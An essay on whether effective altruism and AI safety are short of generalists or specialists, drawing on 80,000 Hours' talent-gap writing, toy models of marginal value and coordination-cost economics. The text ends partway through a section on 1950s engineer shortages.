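# Generalists and specialists in AI safety and effective altruism: are specialist skills in short supply?

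## What is being compared, and where the question came from

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others as much as they can with their money and careers. AI safety is a field of research, policy work and advocacy that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Effective altruists funded and staffed a good deal of early AI safety work, and many of them regard AI safety as their main cause.

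Neither community began by advertising jobs at market pay. AI safety ran almost entirely on volunteer effort until about 2013, according to one observer's impression in Issawiki's *Is AI safety no longer a scenius?* (2021), a page on a personal wiki, and has since become a profession with some prestige. Such a group could be called an "effort-driven community", though the term isn't established. It relies mainly on the time of people who join because they share its aims, where a firm would buy labour. It gets the skills of whoever joins, and these may not be the skills it lacks, so members have argued for a decade about which people are in short supply. One view is that willing generalists are plentiful and people with long training are scarce. In 2026, many in AI safety claim nearly the opposite, that the field is short of generalists.

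### The vocabulary, on a volunteer railway

A steam railway run by weekend volunteers illustrates most of the terms. Suppose forty members are happy to sell tickets, paint carriages and wave flags, and one member can repair a boiler.

The boiler repairer is a specialist, meaning someone with a skill that takes years to acquire and that others in the community cannot quickly replace. If half the members were retired boilermakers, one more would not be a specialist in this sense, however long the apprenticeship. Philosophers in effective altruism have been in this position. They train for years, but philosophy came last among the skills that leaders wanted in 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). The career-advice charity thought this was because the community already had a glut of philosophers.

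Marginal value is what one more person of a particular kind adds to those already there. The railway needs its first ticket seller to open to the public, but the tenth only shortens the queue on a bank holiday. Economists call this fall in marginal value diminishing returns. The ten ticket sellers can still be indispensable as a group, because marginal value concerns only the next one hired.

Ticket sellers and boiler repairers are also complements, meaning that each becomes more valuable when there are more of the other. With a second repairer, the railway can run a second engine, and it then needs more ticket sellers. The fortieth ticket seller's marginal value is low, but it would rise if more engines ran.

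Skill is different from context, which in AI safety means knowledge of the field's ideas, its people and their disputes. On the railway, context includes knowing which engine leaks, which farmer lets the crew cross his field, and which two committee members have not spoken for years. A boilermaker newly arrived from a shipyard is skilled but knows none of this, while a loyal ticket seller may know a lot of it without having a scarce skill.

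Field-building means recruiting, training and placing people, and creating organisations for them to work in. For example, Kairos, an AI safety organisation that started in mid-2024, supports university groups, runs a large research training programme, and holds workshops for people who want to move into the field.

### Two people called generalists

"Generalist" can describe two kinds of people. A generalist researcher can take up many research questions without long training in any one field, and a generalist operator runs programmes, operations or organisations. The railway has a member of each kind. The researcher can take any question, such as whether the bridge can bear a heavier engine or whether visitors would pay for a dining car, and give a decent answer in a fortnight. The operator draws up the rota, renews the insurance and makes sure the gala weekend happens.

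Effective altruists used the word mostly for the researcher at first. In the 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours listed "generalist researchers" as one kind of talent and operations and management as two others. AI safety posts of 2026 usually mean the operator. Among the residents in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) are people who run workshops, compile a directory of talent across organisations, or serve as chiefs of staff. (The boundary is loose: others in the same group build tools for research.)

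An operations director with fifteen years' experience might handle payroll, employment law, audits, leases and reports to funders. She might also have had to dismiss people and close an office. She is a generalist by job title and by the usual scholarly definition, which separates workers with deep knowledge of a single area from workers with knowledge of many areas (Anderson 2011, *Specialists and Generalists*). But her knowledge took fifteen years to acquire, and a bright graduate could not replace her within a few months, so she is a specialist if the term is defined by how long a skill takes to learn.

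One such person is Joping Chai, people and operations manager at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who spoke at *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a 2026 panel on getting into this kind of work. She came from outside the field, after jobs in consulting, e-commerce and Singapore's public service. If Apollo had failed to fill her post, one observer could have recorded the vacancy as a shortage of generalists and another as a shortage of specialists. Both observers would, however, count a new graduate with energy, good judgement and no particular training as a generalist.

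### From funding gaps to talent gaps

The debate over whether skilled people are scarce grew out of a debate about money. Effective altruism formed around the question of how to spend donations well, and its most distinctive career advice was "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job and donating much of the pay. In November 2015, 80,000 Hours published *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, in which co-founder Benjamin Todd argued that this focus on donations led members to neglect problems that money could not readily solve.

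To claim a talent gap is to say that more people with a given skill would add an unusual amount. Todd's more exact definition is that a cause lacks talent of type X if one more paid worker with X would bring much more progress than extra funding equal to that worker's salary. In economists' terms, 10% more of that labour would raise output by far more than 10% more of the money needed to hire it at market rates. The railway secretary who would much rather have a second boiler repairer than the money for that repairer's wages is claiming a talent gap.

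Todd argued that higher salaries would not help much in AI safety at the time, because the relevant skills took many years to learn and few people wanted to learn them. This was his reply to the objection that an employer with enough money can hire the repairer. Two university institutes had just raised large grants and might fail to fill their posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research, and the foundation Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, the amount it estimated the remaining good proposals needed.

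He added a second reason in a footnote and marked it as especially uncertain. If a donor pays ordinary computer scientists to research the risks of AI and they do not care about those risks, the donor cannot easily tell from day to day whether the work is good, and the scientists will struggle to guess which lines of research matter. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The donor then has to look for people who share the aim, and there are not many. This reason is about shared aims and has little to do with length of training, so it would make trusted generalists scarce too.

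The evidence in the article was thin, and Todd presented much of it as his impression. 80,000 Hours had asked only four biomedical professors how much yearly funding they would give up to gain one unusually good researcher. The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two were in the millions. The professors were comparing a good researcher with money, not a specialist with a generalist. Todd also named an exception, the campaign against factory farming, where vegan advocacy charities had many keen volunteers and no money to hire them. He granted that funding gaps have one advantage for a movement, because anybody's money can fill them, while only a few people can fill any given talent gap.

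Todd's 2015 list of what organisations lacked included both specialists and generalists. It named people with in-depth knowledge of policy, AI safety researchers, and researchers, "especially generalists", who could compare causes and estimate cost-effectiveness. For the longer term, he leaned towards specialisation, hoping for a community of experts in many different causes and fearing one that held only the skills with the highest market value, such as software, finance and marketing. In *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?*, Todd (2017) argued that specialisation matters more once people think of themselves as working together.

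### The trouble with "talent"

Many readers wrongly took "talent gap" to mean that any talented person could easily get a job, so people who failed to get one could conclude that they had no talent. In November 2018, 80,000 Hours tried to correct this with *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*. It now held that problems usually lack people with specific skills rather than talent in general, often because narrower profiles are harder to hire for. A talent gap may therefore be evidence that most people cannot easily help.

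80,000 Hours illustrated this with four kinds of people whom work on AI then lacked:

- machine learning researchers, above all those able to do work that defines the field
- people skilled in operations who could run an academic institute or a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff
- strategy and policy researchers able to untangle vague questions in a field without settled methods
- people with the policy expertise and standing to hold influential government posts

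Three of the four profiles explicitly require an understanding of the issues that AI raises as well as skill. The profiles also don't divide cleanly into specialists and generalists. Operations people appear here as an example of a *specific* skill, but by 2026 the field would call them generalists, and the third profile is close to a generalist researcher.

The charity also explained why a shortage of staff does not make it easy to find a job. A typical hiring process accepts 1–10% of applicants, so an employer that accepted three times its usual share would still reject at least 70%. Raising pay to attract staff also has limits. If an organisation with ten equally paid staff raises all salaries by 10% to attract an eleventh person, the ten raises together cost one full salary, so the new hire in effect costs about twice the old salary.

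In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a warning to the top of the 2015 article. The organization wrote that its use of the term "talent gaps" had caused confusion, and that naming the skills in short supply for particular problems was "much more useful" than discussing talent constraints in general.

### Money, then people, then skills

In a later podcast conversation, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd placed these changes in a history of effective altruism, which he divided into stages according to what the movement most lacked.

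Effective altruism was at first short of money. When 80,000 Hours began, its salaries were around £15,000 a year, and an extra $100,000 would have paid four of them. Then, around 2016 or a little earlier, Open Philanthropy began giving on a large scale and other rich donors became interested. Billions of dollars were available in principle, but the number of people had not grown tenfold to match, so for a while capable junior people of almost any kind were in demand. By 2020, a new graduate with no particular training found it, if anything, a little harder to get a job than in 2016. Todd said that work on many of the problems 80,000 Hours highlighted was not held back by a lack of young generalists.

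In this third stage, on Todd's account, they lacked particular skills, such as those of AI safety researchers and of grantmakers, who decide which projects a foundation funds. They also lacked organisational capacity, meaning the ability to find, vet, train and manage people. Todd drew a contrast with Teach For America, which places large numbers of American graduates in schools every year, whereas effective altruism had nothing that could take in a thousand people and give them useful work.

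The two halves of the third stage imply different shortages. If particular skills are missing, a young generalist adds little because she lacks them. If capacity is missing, she adds little because nobody has time to manage her, and the people in short supply are managers and founders of organisations, whom people in AI safety in 2026 call generalists. Todd expected managers and founders to be scarce because they, like grantmakers, are complements to money and so become more valuable as unspent funding grows.

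His views were tentative. He guessed, without good data, that the number of committed people was growing by perhaps 30% a year. More people of every kind were still useful, and the stages described only which shortage was most pressing. The stages could also recur. If organisations learned to absorb newcomers, the movement might run short of generally talented people again, or of money, and in a larger community coordination might become the main difficulty.

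### The claim in three parts

A bolder claim has grown out of this history, and it goes further than Todd did.

1. Generalists accumulate. A community that recruits by its aims keeps drawing in motivated, broadly capable people. This is a claim about numbers, and it would fail if such people left, trained as something else or stopped coming.
2. Their marginal value falls fast. Each further generalist soon adds much less than the one before. "Fast" carries most of the weight here, because returns diminish for nearly every kind of worker, specialists included.
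3. Specialists stay scarce. The shortage lasts after people have noticed it, despite higher pay, training schemes and public appeals. A shortage that closes within two or three years of an appeal would count against this part.

Some parts of the claim can be true while others are false. A railway may have forty ticket sellers but have a use for all of them on gala weekends, or it may lack a boiler repairer only until the apprentice qualifies. The first two parts need testing separately for people who can research anything and for people who can run anything, because a community may have too many of one group and hardly any of the other.

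## The argument that one more specialist adds more than one more generalist

The argument for specialists starts with how easily people can replace one another. A generalist can take over most of another generalist's work after a few weeks. Suppose the steam railway has five jobs that any member could do, worth 50, 30, 20, 10 and 5 points a season, and four volunteers hold the four most valuable. A fifth volunteer joins and takes the 50-point job at the ticket window. The previous ticket seller moves to the 30-point job, and the other three each move down one job, which leaves one of them weeding the platform for 5 points. The railway gains 5 points a season, whichever job the newcomer takes.

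A newcomer who put her own contribution at 50 would overestimate it by a factor of ten. *Doing good together*, 80,000 Hours' guide to coordination, describes the same mechanism. In a community whose members share their aims, somebody else will fill the most valuable posts if she doesn't. The guide also warns against counting her contribution as zero, because taking a post that another member would have taken frees that member for other work, whose value counts too.

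Now let a boiler repairer join. Nobody was doing repairs, so nobody moves down, and the railway gains the whole value of a second working engine, say 40 points. She can also weed the platform on a slack Sunday, whereas the ticket seller can't mend a boiler. That puts a floor under her value at roughly the generalist's level. (The floor isn't always there. Plenty of fine mathematicians would be a menace in charge of payroll.)

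The comparison favours her because the engine was worth repairing. A member who restores stained glass also has a skill that nobody else on the railway has, but that skill is of no use to a railway without stained glass.

### Separate returns

A formula with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on how many people of each kind are already there. Let V be the total value of a community's work, G its number of generalists and S its number of specialists:

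V = 100 ln(1+G) + 100 ln(1+S)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises steeply at first and then ever more slowly, without levelling off. Both kinds of worker have the same curve and the same weight of 100, and neither affects the other. Marginal value is the slope of the curve, which is 100/(1+G) for generalists and 100/(1+S) for specialists. With 99 generalists and 4 specialists, the slopes are 1 and 20. (Adding a whole person gives 0.995 and 18.2, which is close enough.)

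Suppose a specialist's full career is worth 20 times a generalist's, but training takes 5 years of a 40-year career and only 40% of those who try succeed. The expected value of trying is then 20 × 35/40 × 0.4 = 7, compared with 1 for remaining a generalist. The break-even success rate is about 6%. This assumes that people who fail contribute nothing afterwards. If they return to generalist work for the remaining 35 years, the break-even rate falls below 1%.

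This doesn't mean that all 99 generalists should retrain. Once 40 have tried and 16 have succeeded, the community has 59 generalists and 20 specialists, with marginal values of about 1.7 and 4.8. After allowing for the training years and the failures, trying to become a specialist is also worth about 1.7, so a forty-first person would add no more by retraining than by remaining a generalist.

The two curves are identical here, so the gap of twenty to one comes entirely from the numbers already present and doesn't show that returns diminish faster for generalists. The gap would reverse in a community with 4 generalists and 99 specialists. At the numbers given, the specialists' marginal value falls faster. A fifth specialist lowers the value of the next one from 20 to 16.7, while a hundredth generalist lowers the value of the next by 1%.

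The claim that the value of adding a generalist falls unusually fast as their number grows needs its own evidence. The relevant comparison is between what the twentieth generalist adds and what the twentieth specialist adds, which is much harder to observe than a head count.

### Where the curve comes from

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives a reason to model the benefit of effort as logarithmic. It considers a field with many separate problems of widely varying difficulty, where about as many take ten days as take a hundred or a thousand. He assumes that harder problems are no more valuable on average than easier ones, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. If people start with the easiest problems, the thousand-day batch takes ten times as much work as the hundred-day batch and yields about the same benefit. Each doubling of total effort therefore produces roughly the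 same improvement, as a logarithm would predict. Choosing problems by benefit per unit of effort leads to much the same curve.

People rarely know which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which they work on every problem at once. He took 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. With logarithmic returns, the marginal return after 1,000 units of effort would be a fifth of what it was after 200. In his spreadsheet it was about a quarter. He was sceptical even of this small difference, because it arises when a field runs out of problems, and real fields tend to find new ones. Returns apparently diminish even when people know little about which problems to prioritise.

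Cotton-Barratt's reasoning covers effort of any kind, so it doesn't justify drawing a steeper curve for generalists. He also warns that the approximation breaks down near the beginning and end of a field. In a companion essay, he cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a logarithmic curve in mature fields and a square-root curve in young ones. Wagner-Döbler counted first-rate contributors, and it is unclear how well their number tracks progress.

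The choice of curve matters a good deal for a young field like AI safety. If square roots replace both logarithms, then with the same 99 generalists and 4 specialists, one more specialist adds about 4.5 times as much as one more generalist, down from 20 times. Retraining is then worth about 1.6 times as much as staying put, and it breaks even at a success rate of about 26%. Some people would still retrain at those odds, but the case for doing so is no longer overwhelming.

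Returns may also rise before they fall. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes a framework in which a growing organisation gets increasing returns to its size up to some threshold and decreasing returns after it. For example, if a train needs a driver, a fireman and a guard, the first two recruits add nothing and the third allows the train to run. A community below the threshold gains more from its next recruit than from the previous one, whether or not the recruit has a rare skill. Data might settle whether returns rise first, but according to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure returns to research effort, two existing methods have limited applicability or accuracy.

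### When each makes the other more valuable

The first formula leaves out the fact that a second engine needs ticket sellers. A different illustration treats the two kinds of worker as complements:

V = √(G·S)

If either number is zero, no work gets done at all. The marginal values now depend on both numbers.

| Generalists | Specialists | One more generalist adds | One more specialist adds |
|---|---|---|---|
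| 100 | 4 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 25 | 100 | 1 | 0.25 |

With 4 specialists, one more specialist adds 25 times as much as one more generalist. With 25 specialists, the ratio drops to 4, partly because each generalist has become two and a half times as valuable, even though the number of generalists hasn't changed. When specialists outnumber generalists by four to one, one more generalist adds more than one more specialist.

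More specialists therefore raise the value of generalists. A community might accurately report a shortage of researchers one year and a shortage of people to manage them some years later, because it had since hired the researchers it needed. This could not happen under the separate-returns formula, where the next generalist would be worth 1 however many specialists arrived. One way to tell which formula is closer to the truth is to see what happens to demand for generalists after a wave of specialist hiring.

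One way generalists make specialists more valuable is by saving them time. Davidson (2026), a job-seeker moving into AI safety from commercial work, wrote in a forum comment that generalists should take over work from specialists. Davidson has an interest in the answer, but the gain can be large. Suppose three researchers each lose 15 hours of a 40-hour week to visas, invoices and room bookings. An assistant who takes over 10 of those hours from each would add 30 hours of research a week, while a fourth researcher with the same paperwork would add 25.

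The square-root formula also assumes that the ideal mix is equal numbers of generalists and specialists, because only then does one more of either add the same amount. Real work may need a very different mix. Suppose a railway can use 25 ticket sellers, guards and gardeners for every boiler repairer. If a community needs the same ratio, then 100 generalists and 4 specialists are in balance, and one more of either adds the same amount. A lopsided head count is therefore weak evidence of a shortage until somebody works out what mix the work requires.

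### Skills that a few people should have

Both formulas group all specialists together, but a tax lawyer can't do a virologist's work. Each skill has its own curve, and in a small community most skills have one specialist or none. For some skills, the community could use one to five people but would have almost no use for fifty.

Effective altruists have suggested many specialties that may be in short supply. One is US tax law, since some members have complicated finances but can't afford to keep a lawyer on retainer. Two to five people might meet that need. Other suggestions include psychiatry, methods other than randomised trials for evaluating charities, and close knowledge of a particular religion or social movement.

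Suppose such a skill has a weight of 10 in the separate-returns formula, a tenth of the weight of generalist work, and that nobody in the community has it. The first person to acquire it adds 6.9, the second 4.1, the third 2.9 and the fourth 2.2. Under the same training assumptions as before, the expected values of trying are about 2.4, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.8, against 1 for staying a generalist. The first two people should therefore try to learn the skill, the third roughly breaks even, and the fourth should learn something else. If the skill's weight were below about 4, even the first person could expect to add more by staying a generalist.

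On this version of the argument, specialists add more by spreading across many fields than by all retraining in the same admired one. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, said in a 2013 call that 80,000 Hours later quoted that he wanted more people "scattering into all kinds of areas" and becoming very good at things outside the movement's core competencies. This is harder to organise than fundraising because everyone should be doing something different, and two members who read the same list of neglected skills may both pick tax law.

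In *Doing good together*, 80,000 Hours recommends a "portfolio approach", in which members of a community consider how best to distribute everyone across the open roles, and each moves towards the role where she has the greatest advantage over the others. One donor might become expert in health charities and share what she learns, while other donors do the same for other causes. This works only if people know what the others are doing and trust their judgement.

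Many narrow skills can also be hired, which weakens the argument. A community with money can pay a tax adviser by the hour instead of persuading a member to spend years in training. A member's own expertise is worth more when the work also requires context. For example, a psychiatrist who already understands effective altruists' vocabulary and worries has an advantage that an outside psychiatrist would need time to acquire. Some narrow skills also never amount to a full-time job, and for those the calculation above overstates what the specialist adds, because it assumes 35 full years of work.

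### From exploration to implementation

*Making Effective Altruism Enormous* (2022), David Manheim's case for growing the movement at least a thousandfold, argues that the balance between generalists and specialists may shift as a cause ages. Manheim says a young cause needs generalists to investigate it, but when it later moves to implementation, it lacks money to pay people to carry out the work, and the bar for entry rises. His example is reducing global biological risks, where he thinks growth in the number of people involved leads to demand for much more specific skills, so most people can't contribute directly.

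He sees this pattern in the movement's past. Over a decade, people who had worked on global health seemed to switch to animal welfare, and then perhaps to biosecurity or AI safety, as each cause stopped needing intensive investigation and started needing organisations and funding. This is an impression, unsupported by counts of who moved or why, and a change in donors' interests could have caused the same moves.

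If Manheim is right, generalists can leave a cause when their value in it falls and start on a newer one. He expects people to keep identifying new causes, so a generalist's marginal value to the whole movement could stay well above their marginal value in any mature cause. Being able to switch causes helps effective altruism more than it helps AI safety, which is a single field, though a broad one with new questions of its own.

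The generalists Manheim discusses are researchers. A cause that has begun to need organisations also needs people to found and run them, so the same change that makes generalist researchers less valuable should make generalists who can do this work more valuable. Manheim says effective altruist organisations already need operations, finance and middle management, among other things. He also reports that everyone he knows working in the movement struggles to find people with idiosyncratic skills or narrow expertise.

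Specialists also cannot easily move to whichever field needs more people. Manheim points out that a petroleum engineer who switches to AI safety becomes a novice and risks her career for a small chance of being useful. He suspects she could do more good in geothermal energy, where she could still use her training.

### The cost of coordinating specialists

If specialising is so valuable, something must stop everyone from doing it in ever narrower fields. Adam Smith thought the limit was the size of the market. A village, for example, can't keep a heart surgeon busy. The economists Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that the usual limit is the cost of getting specialists to work together.

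In their model, a team has to complete a range of tasks, and its output equals its output on the task where it produces least. The members start out identical and divide the tasks equally. As the team grows, each member does a narrower range of tasks and gets better at them, so the gross output per member, B, rises. The coordination cost per member, C, also rises, because people shirk more when they receive a smaller share of the result, members can hold up the rest of the team to get better terms, and messages get lost. Net output per member is B − C, and the best team size is the one at which further division would raise C as much as B.

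Suppose, to take invented numbers, that B is 10√n and C is n for a team of n people. Someone working alone nets 9, and each person in a team of 25 nets 25. In a team of 100, each person is a highly skilled specialist but nets nothing, because coordination uses up the entire gain.

Becker and Murphy point out that most paediatricians don't specialise in one childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several doctors to find out. Some do specialise in diseases that take extensive knowledge to detect and treat, such as cancer and liver disease. In another of their examples, a historian who studied only a few years of the past would know them better than anybody, but would have to coordinate constantly with colleagues who worked on the years before and after. Some people avoid the need to coordinate by training in two fields, such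 as economists who also take a law degree. Fewer health economists take a medical degree, which is a much larger investment.

This counts against the claim that the next recruit should be a specialist. In the example, a twenty-sixth specialist adds about 25 to the team's total output. Someone who did no specialist work but cut the team's coordination costs by a tenth would add 62.5, and any cut of more than 4% would add more than the extra specialist. Becker and Murphy describe coordinating different types of labour and capital as an important function of entrepreneurs. In an AI safety organisation, much of that work falls to generalist operators, such as a founder, a chief of staff or an operations director.

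Coordination could be easier or harder in an effort-driven community than in a firm. Becker and Murphy think that altruism within families makes coordination easier, because relatives are less inclined to shirk or to grab a larger share, and shared aims might have a similar effect among colleagues. But they also follow the economist Friedrich Hayek in crediting prices with much of the coordination in a market economy. Volunteers have no wages that would rise when a skill such as boiler repair is scarce.

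Market size may also matter more in effective altruism than Becker and Murphy suggest. They point out that a large city has many psychiatrists and translators with nearly the same skills, so a lack of customers can't be what stops them from specializing further, but they accept that it may be in small towns. Manheim estimated that at most 10,000 people strongly embraced effective altruism when he wrote, so for most skills its market is about as small as a small town's.

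The theory does support specialists in one respect. General knowledge makes training in a narrow task more productive, so the best degree of specialisation rises as knowledge grows. If a gain in knowledge changes the 10 in the example to 12, the best team grows from 25 people to 36. Becker and Murphy note that probably no more than 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American physicians in recent years. Their explanation is compatible with Manheim's stages. A specialist has little to master in a field where little is known, and her advantage should grow as the field does. But Becker and Murphy offer examples rather than a statistical test, and concede that a determined critic could reinterpret many of them in terms of market size.

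### What the conclusion depends on

The twenty-to-one result holds only if the two kinds of work are about equally important in total. The two weights of 100 express that assumption, and they were not based on evidence. If generalist work mattered twenty times as much in total, the hundredth generalist would add as much as the fifth specialist.

The result also depends on how people are grouped. Suppose that 95 of the 99 generalists are researchers and 4 are operators. If neither group can do the other's job, each needs its own curve. With the same weight of 100, one more operator is then worth 20, as much as one more specialist. The calculation that counted against recruiting generalists now supports recruiting operators.

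The formulas leave out differences in ability between people of the same kind. 80,000 Hours argued in 2015 that the best researchers are much more productive than the median one. If people differ enough, someone with great talent for management and modest talent for science should manage, even in a community with plenty of managers. A newly trained specialist must also find an employer with time to supervise her, or her skill goes unused. And if higher pay can attract trained specialists from outside the community, no member needs to spend years training.

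Finally, the result depends on the length of the career. Someone who expects the decisive period for AI safety to end within ten years should replace the 40 in the calculation with 10. Five years of training then take up half of her time. With logarithmic returns, the specialist route is still worth four times as much as the generalist one. With the square-root curve for young fields, it is worth only about 0.9 times as much, and in that case she should stay a generalist.

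## Why a community might not produce the specialists it needs

If one more specialist adds many times as much as one more generalist, people who want to do the most good ought to notice and train as specialists. In an ordinary labour market, higher pay would prompt them to. *Demand and Supply*, a chapter in Blank and Stigler's 1957 book on American scientific personnel, gives the textbook account, in which a shortage of engineers raises their salaries, more people then study engineering, and the shortage ends.

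Effective altruists choose careers based partly on what their friends admire, what advisers recommend and what they think the community will need. Any of these can steer a capable person away from long training.

### The jobs that friends admire

In *The career and the community*, Richard Ngo (2019) feared that calling the movement "skills-constrained" would mislead people, as the talk of talent gaps had. But he thought that social life influenced careers at least as much as slogans did. The people who hand out money and advice tend to work at effective altruist organisations, and are older and better connected than the students who consult them. They believe in their organisations and don't want to speak badly of their friends' employers. Students want to stay in this social circle, so a job at one of these organisations becomes the default ambition.

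Employers unintentionally strengthen the pull of these jobs by each seeking as many applicants as possible. Having many applicants makes the jobs look worth having, and the resulting selectivity makes them more prestigious. Ngo asked how much worse the sixth-best applicant to Open Philanthropy could be than the fifth, and whether that difference mattered more than what the fifth could do elsewhere.

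He thought the drawback was lost experience, because nearly all the best mentors for most skills work outside effective altruism. A future researcher might learn more from a professor who supervises well, and a future operations manager might learn more from a successful founder. He guessed that a new graduate takes between six months and two years to become a net benefit to an employer. After some years elsewhere, the same person might be over ten times as valuable in the same role, though he was very uncertain about this.

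In *EA jobs provide scarce non-monetary goods*, published the same month, Milan Griffes offered the related hypothesis that these jobs provide status and belonging as well as a salary. If so, cutting salaries, which a friend had told him was the obvious economic response to so many applicants, might not reduce their number much. Five years in a virology laboratory or a government ministry would provide little of that status or belonging, however useful the training.

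Jobs at effective altruist organisations were also easier to apply for. One of Ngo's readers, a mathematician who had studied in Germany, considered doing a doctorate in political science in the United States. He found it much easier to talk to senior staff at these organisations than to a professor at a top American university. He also observed that the organisations advertised many roles that almost any smart undergraduate could apply for, while other recommended careers often required specialised skills, such as programming or Chinese.

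A member of 80,000 Hours' staff gave the most substantial reply. She agreed that most of the highest-impact jobs are outside effective altruist organisations and take a long time to reach, but she doubted that general prestige was the way to get them. Her example was Jason Matheny, who founded CSET, a Washington think tank on security and emerging technology. His credentials and contacts were in intelligence and national security, and she thought he couldn't have founded it after a career in management consulting. She also met many people who barely knew that effective altruist organisations existed, and the social pull towards working at them was too weak for these people. Another reader remembered a bias against jobs at these organisations a few years earlier, which the talk of talent gaps was meant to correct.

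All this is testimony, and Ngo warned that many of his claims were unsubstantiated. His argument also isn't quite a case for specialists, because someone who leaves for five years and learns to run a large team comes back as a better generalist operator. Another reader called the organisations "experience-constrained", which fits Ngo's argument better than a shortage of narrow skills does. If he is right, the social pull leaves a community short of experienced managers as well as trained scientists.

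### Keeping one's options open

Effective altruists also value being able to switch causes when the evidence changes. Long training makes this harder, because someone who has spent six years on the genetics of crop diseases has less to offer if the community decides that another problem matters more.

Specializing may still be worth the risk for a group. Suppose ten members each train in a different skill, and each skill has an even chance of still mattering when the training ends. A trainee produces 10 points of value a year if their skill matters and 1 if it doesn't, while a member who stays flexible produces 3 either way. The ten trainees would produce an expected 55 points a year, compared with 30 from ten flexible members. Training has the higher expected value as long as each skill has more than about a 22% chance of mattering.

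But each trainee has an even chance of ending up a third as valuable as she would otherwise have been. A foundation can fund ten risky projects and accept the failures, whereas a person has one career. Ngo argued that a failed gamble hurts more in a community that assigns status largely by how much good people do, and that this adds to the appeal of a job at an effective altruist organisation, where social position is safe. He wanted the community to say explicitly that people whose projects achieve little still belong.

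He also thought that the most important skills transfer fairly well. Experience of leading one team helps with leading another, and a doctorate teaches people how to do research in their field more than it makes them expert in one topic. If so, people give up less by committing to a specialty than they seem to. How much they give up must depend on the skill, though, since a statistician can move from epidemics to AI but an authority on poxviruses would have to start again.

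Staying flexible works when a capable person can fill the gaps within months, but a community in which everybody stayed flexible would have nobody with a skill that takes six years to learn. In the discussion of Denise Melchin's *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, one reader made a reasonable case for flexibility. He recalled that the shortages effective altruists talked about had moved between web developers, AI strategy researchers and operations staff. Since nobody could predict the next one precisely, he thought a person with broad skills might do best to fill whichever gap was most urgent.

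### Years of training, and someone to provide it

A community has to wait for specialists even if it has many willing recruits. According to *Workforce Trends in Computer Science* (Bound and Morales, 2016), economists who study scientists and engineers have long stressed that the supply of these workers can't respond much in the short run, because more people have to earn degrees first.

The wait for specialists may be longer in a young field, because universities offer no degree in the subject and newcomers learn by working with someone who already knows it. If ten specialists each train two newcomers at a time, training takes five years, and 40% of trainees succeed, then each teacher produces 0.8 new specialists every five years. If they all stay and teach, the ten become 18 after five years and about 32 after ten. A field that needed ten specialists at the start, and whose needs grew by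 15% a year, would need about 20 and then 40. Hundreds of extra applicants wouldn't close the gap, because each teacher could still train only two at a time.

If each teacher could take three trainees instead of two, there would be 22 specialists after five years and 48 after ten, more than the field needed. The limit is therefore teachers' time. *Dealing with Network Constraints (My Model of EA Careers)*, an essay prompted by the fierce competition for jobs in effective altruism, described the movement as short of managers and mentors as well as talent. That was the writer's impression, but it would explain how a field could turn away keen applicants while it lacked trained people. Ngo's remedy is to learn from professors and employers elsewhere, but this works only for skills they can teach.

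### Who else will turn up

A person has a comparative advantage in the work where she is furthest ahead of other people, or least far behind them. Melchin advised effective altruists to ask which traits the community lacked and to fill the gap if they could. She thought they often compared themselves with the wrong people. Someone whose friends are all gifted founders may conclude that she should do something else, even though she would be one of the best founders in the community. People outside the community matter to the comparison too, because the world already has plenty of development economists to work at the United Nations.

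She also thought that some people with rare skills would be more useful to a cause other than their own. In her example, Allison has a doctorate in machine learning but cares most about animals, while Bettina is an economist and former farm-animal activist who now worries about AI. Both causes would gain if they swapped. Readers doubted that many people would swap. People who did might be less motivated, and if Bettina later backed out, Allison would have spent years learning things she couldn't use to help animals.

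The most awkward objection was that the comparison should include people who haven't joined the community yet. In one reader's example, C is 50% better than D at operations and 75% better at research. The community is short of operations staff, so C takes the operations job and D does research. Then E joins, who is better than C at operations. C would now be more useful in research, but would find it much harder to switch.

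Invented figures can show roughly how much the mistake matters. Suppose D is worth 10 points a year in either job, so that C is worth 15 in operations and 17.5 in research, and count operations points double because of the shortage. Together they produce 40 points a year if C takes the operations job and 37.5 if D does. When E arrives and takes the only operations post, whoever held it moves to research and does it half as well as if they had trained for it from the start. C and D then produce 18.75 points a year if C had the post and 22.5 if D had it. Over a 40-year career, C was right to choose operations only if E does not arrive for at least 24 years.

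The reader concluded, more bleakly, that by the time anyone was ready to do a job that 80,000 Hours recommended, that job would almost certainly no longer be the best choice. Someone at 80,000 Hours replied that this was too strong, because its recommendations already tried to allow for the effect. They added that its next survey would ask about shortages further ahead. Another suggestion was that people compare themselves with everyone in the world, as a stand-in for the community's future members.

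A different reader tried to predict who would join the community. He noted that universities produce about as many biologists as mathematicians and computer scientists, but the community probably wants five to ten times as many people working on AI as on biological risks. If future members resemble graduates in general, enough biologists will join anyway, so someone equally suited to both fields should choose AI. But people working on AI already outnumbered those working on biological risks by more than ten to one, which suggested choosing biology instead. He also saw a weak reason not to specialise in a skill when the community needs only two or three experts, since it might find them as it grows, but if everyone reasons this way about a skill, nobody learns it.

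One critic thought Melchin had misapplied the concept, because two people with the same values have no need to trade, and each should do whatever adds most, given what others are doing. On this view, coordination matters only when there are few jobs. When there are many, the hundredth operations worker adds nearly as much as the ninety-ninth. Coordination therefore matters in a narrow specialty that needs two people. A third person who trains for it may waste five years, and nothing would be lost if she didn't train.

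### When pay lags behind demand

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Americans worried about a shortage of engineers, and economists wondered what a shortage could mean when pay was free to rise. *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (Arrow and Capron, 1959) argued that demand had grown so fast that pay was always catching up.

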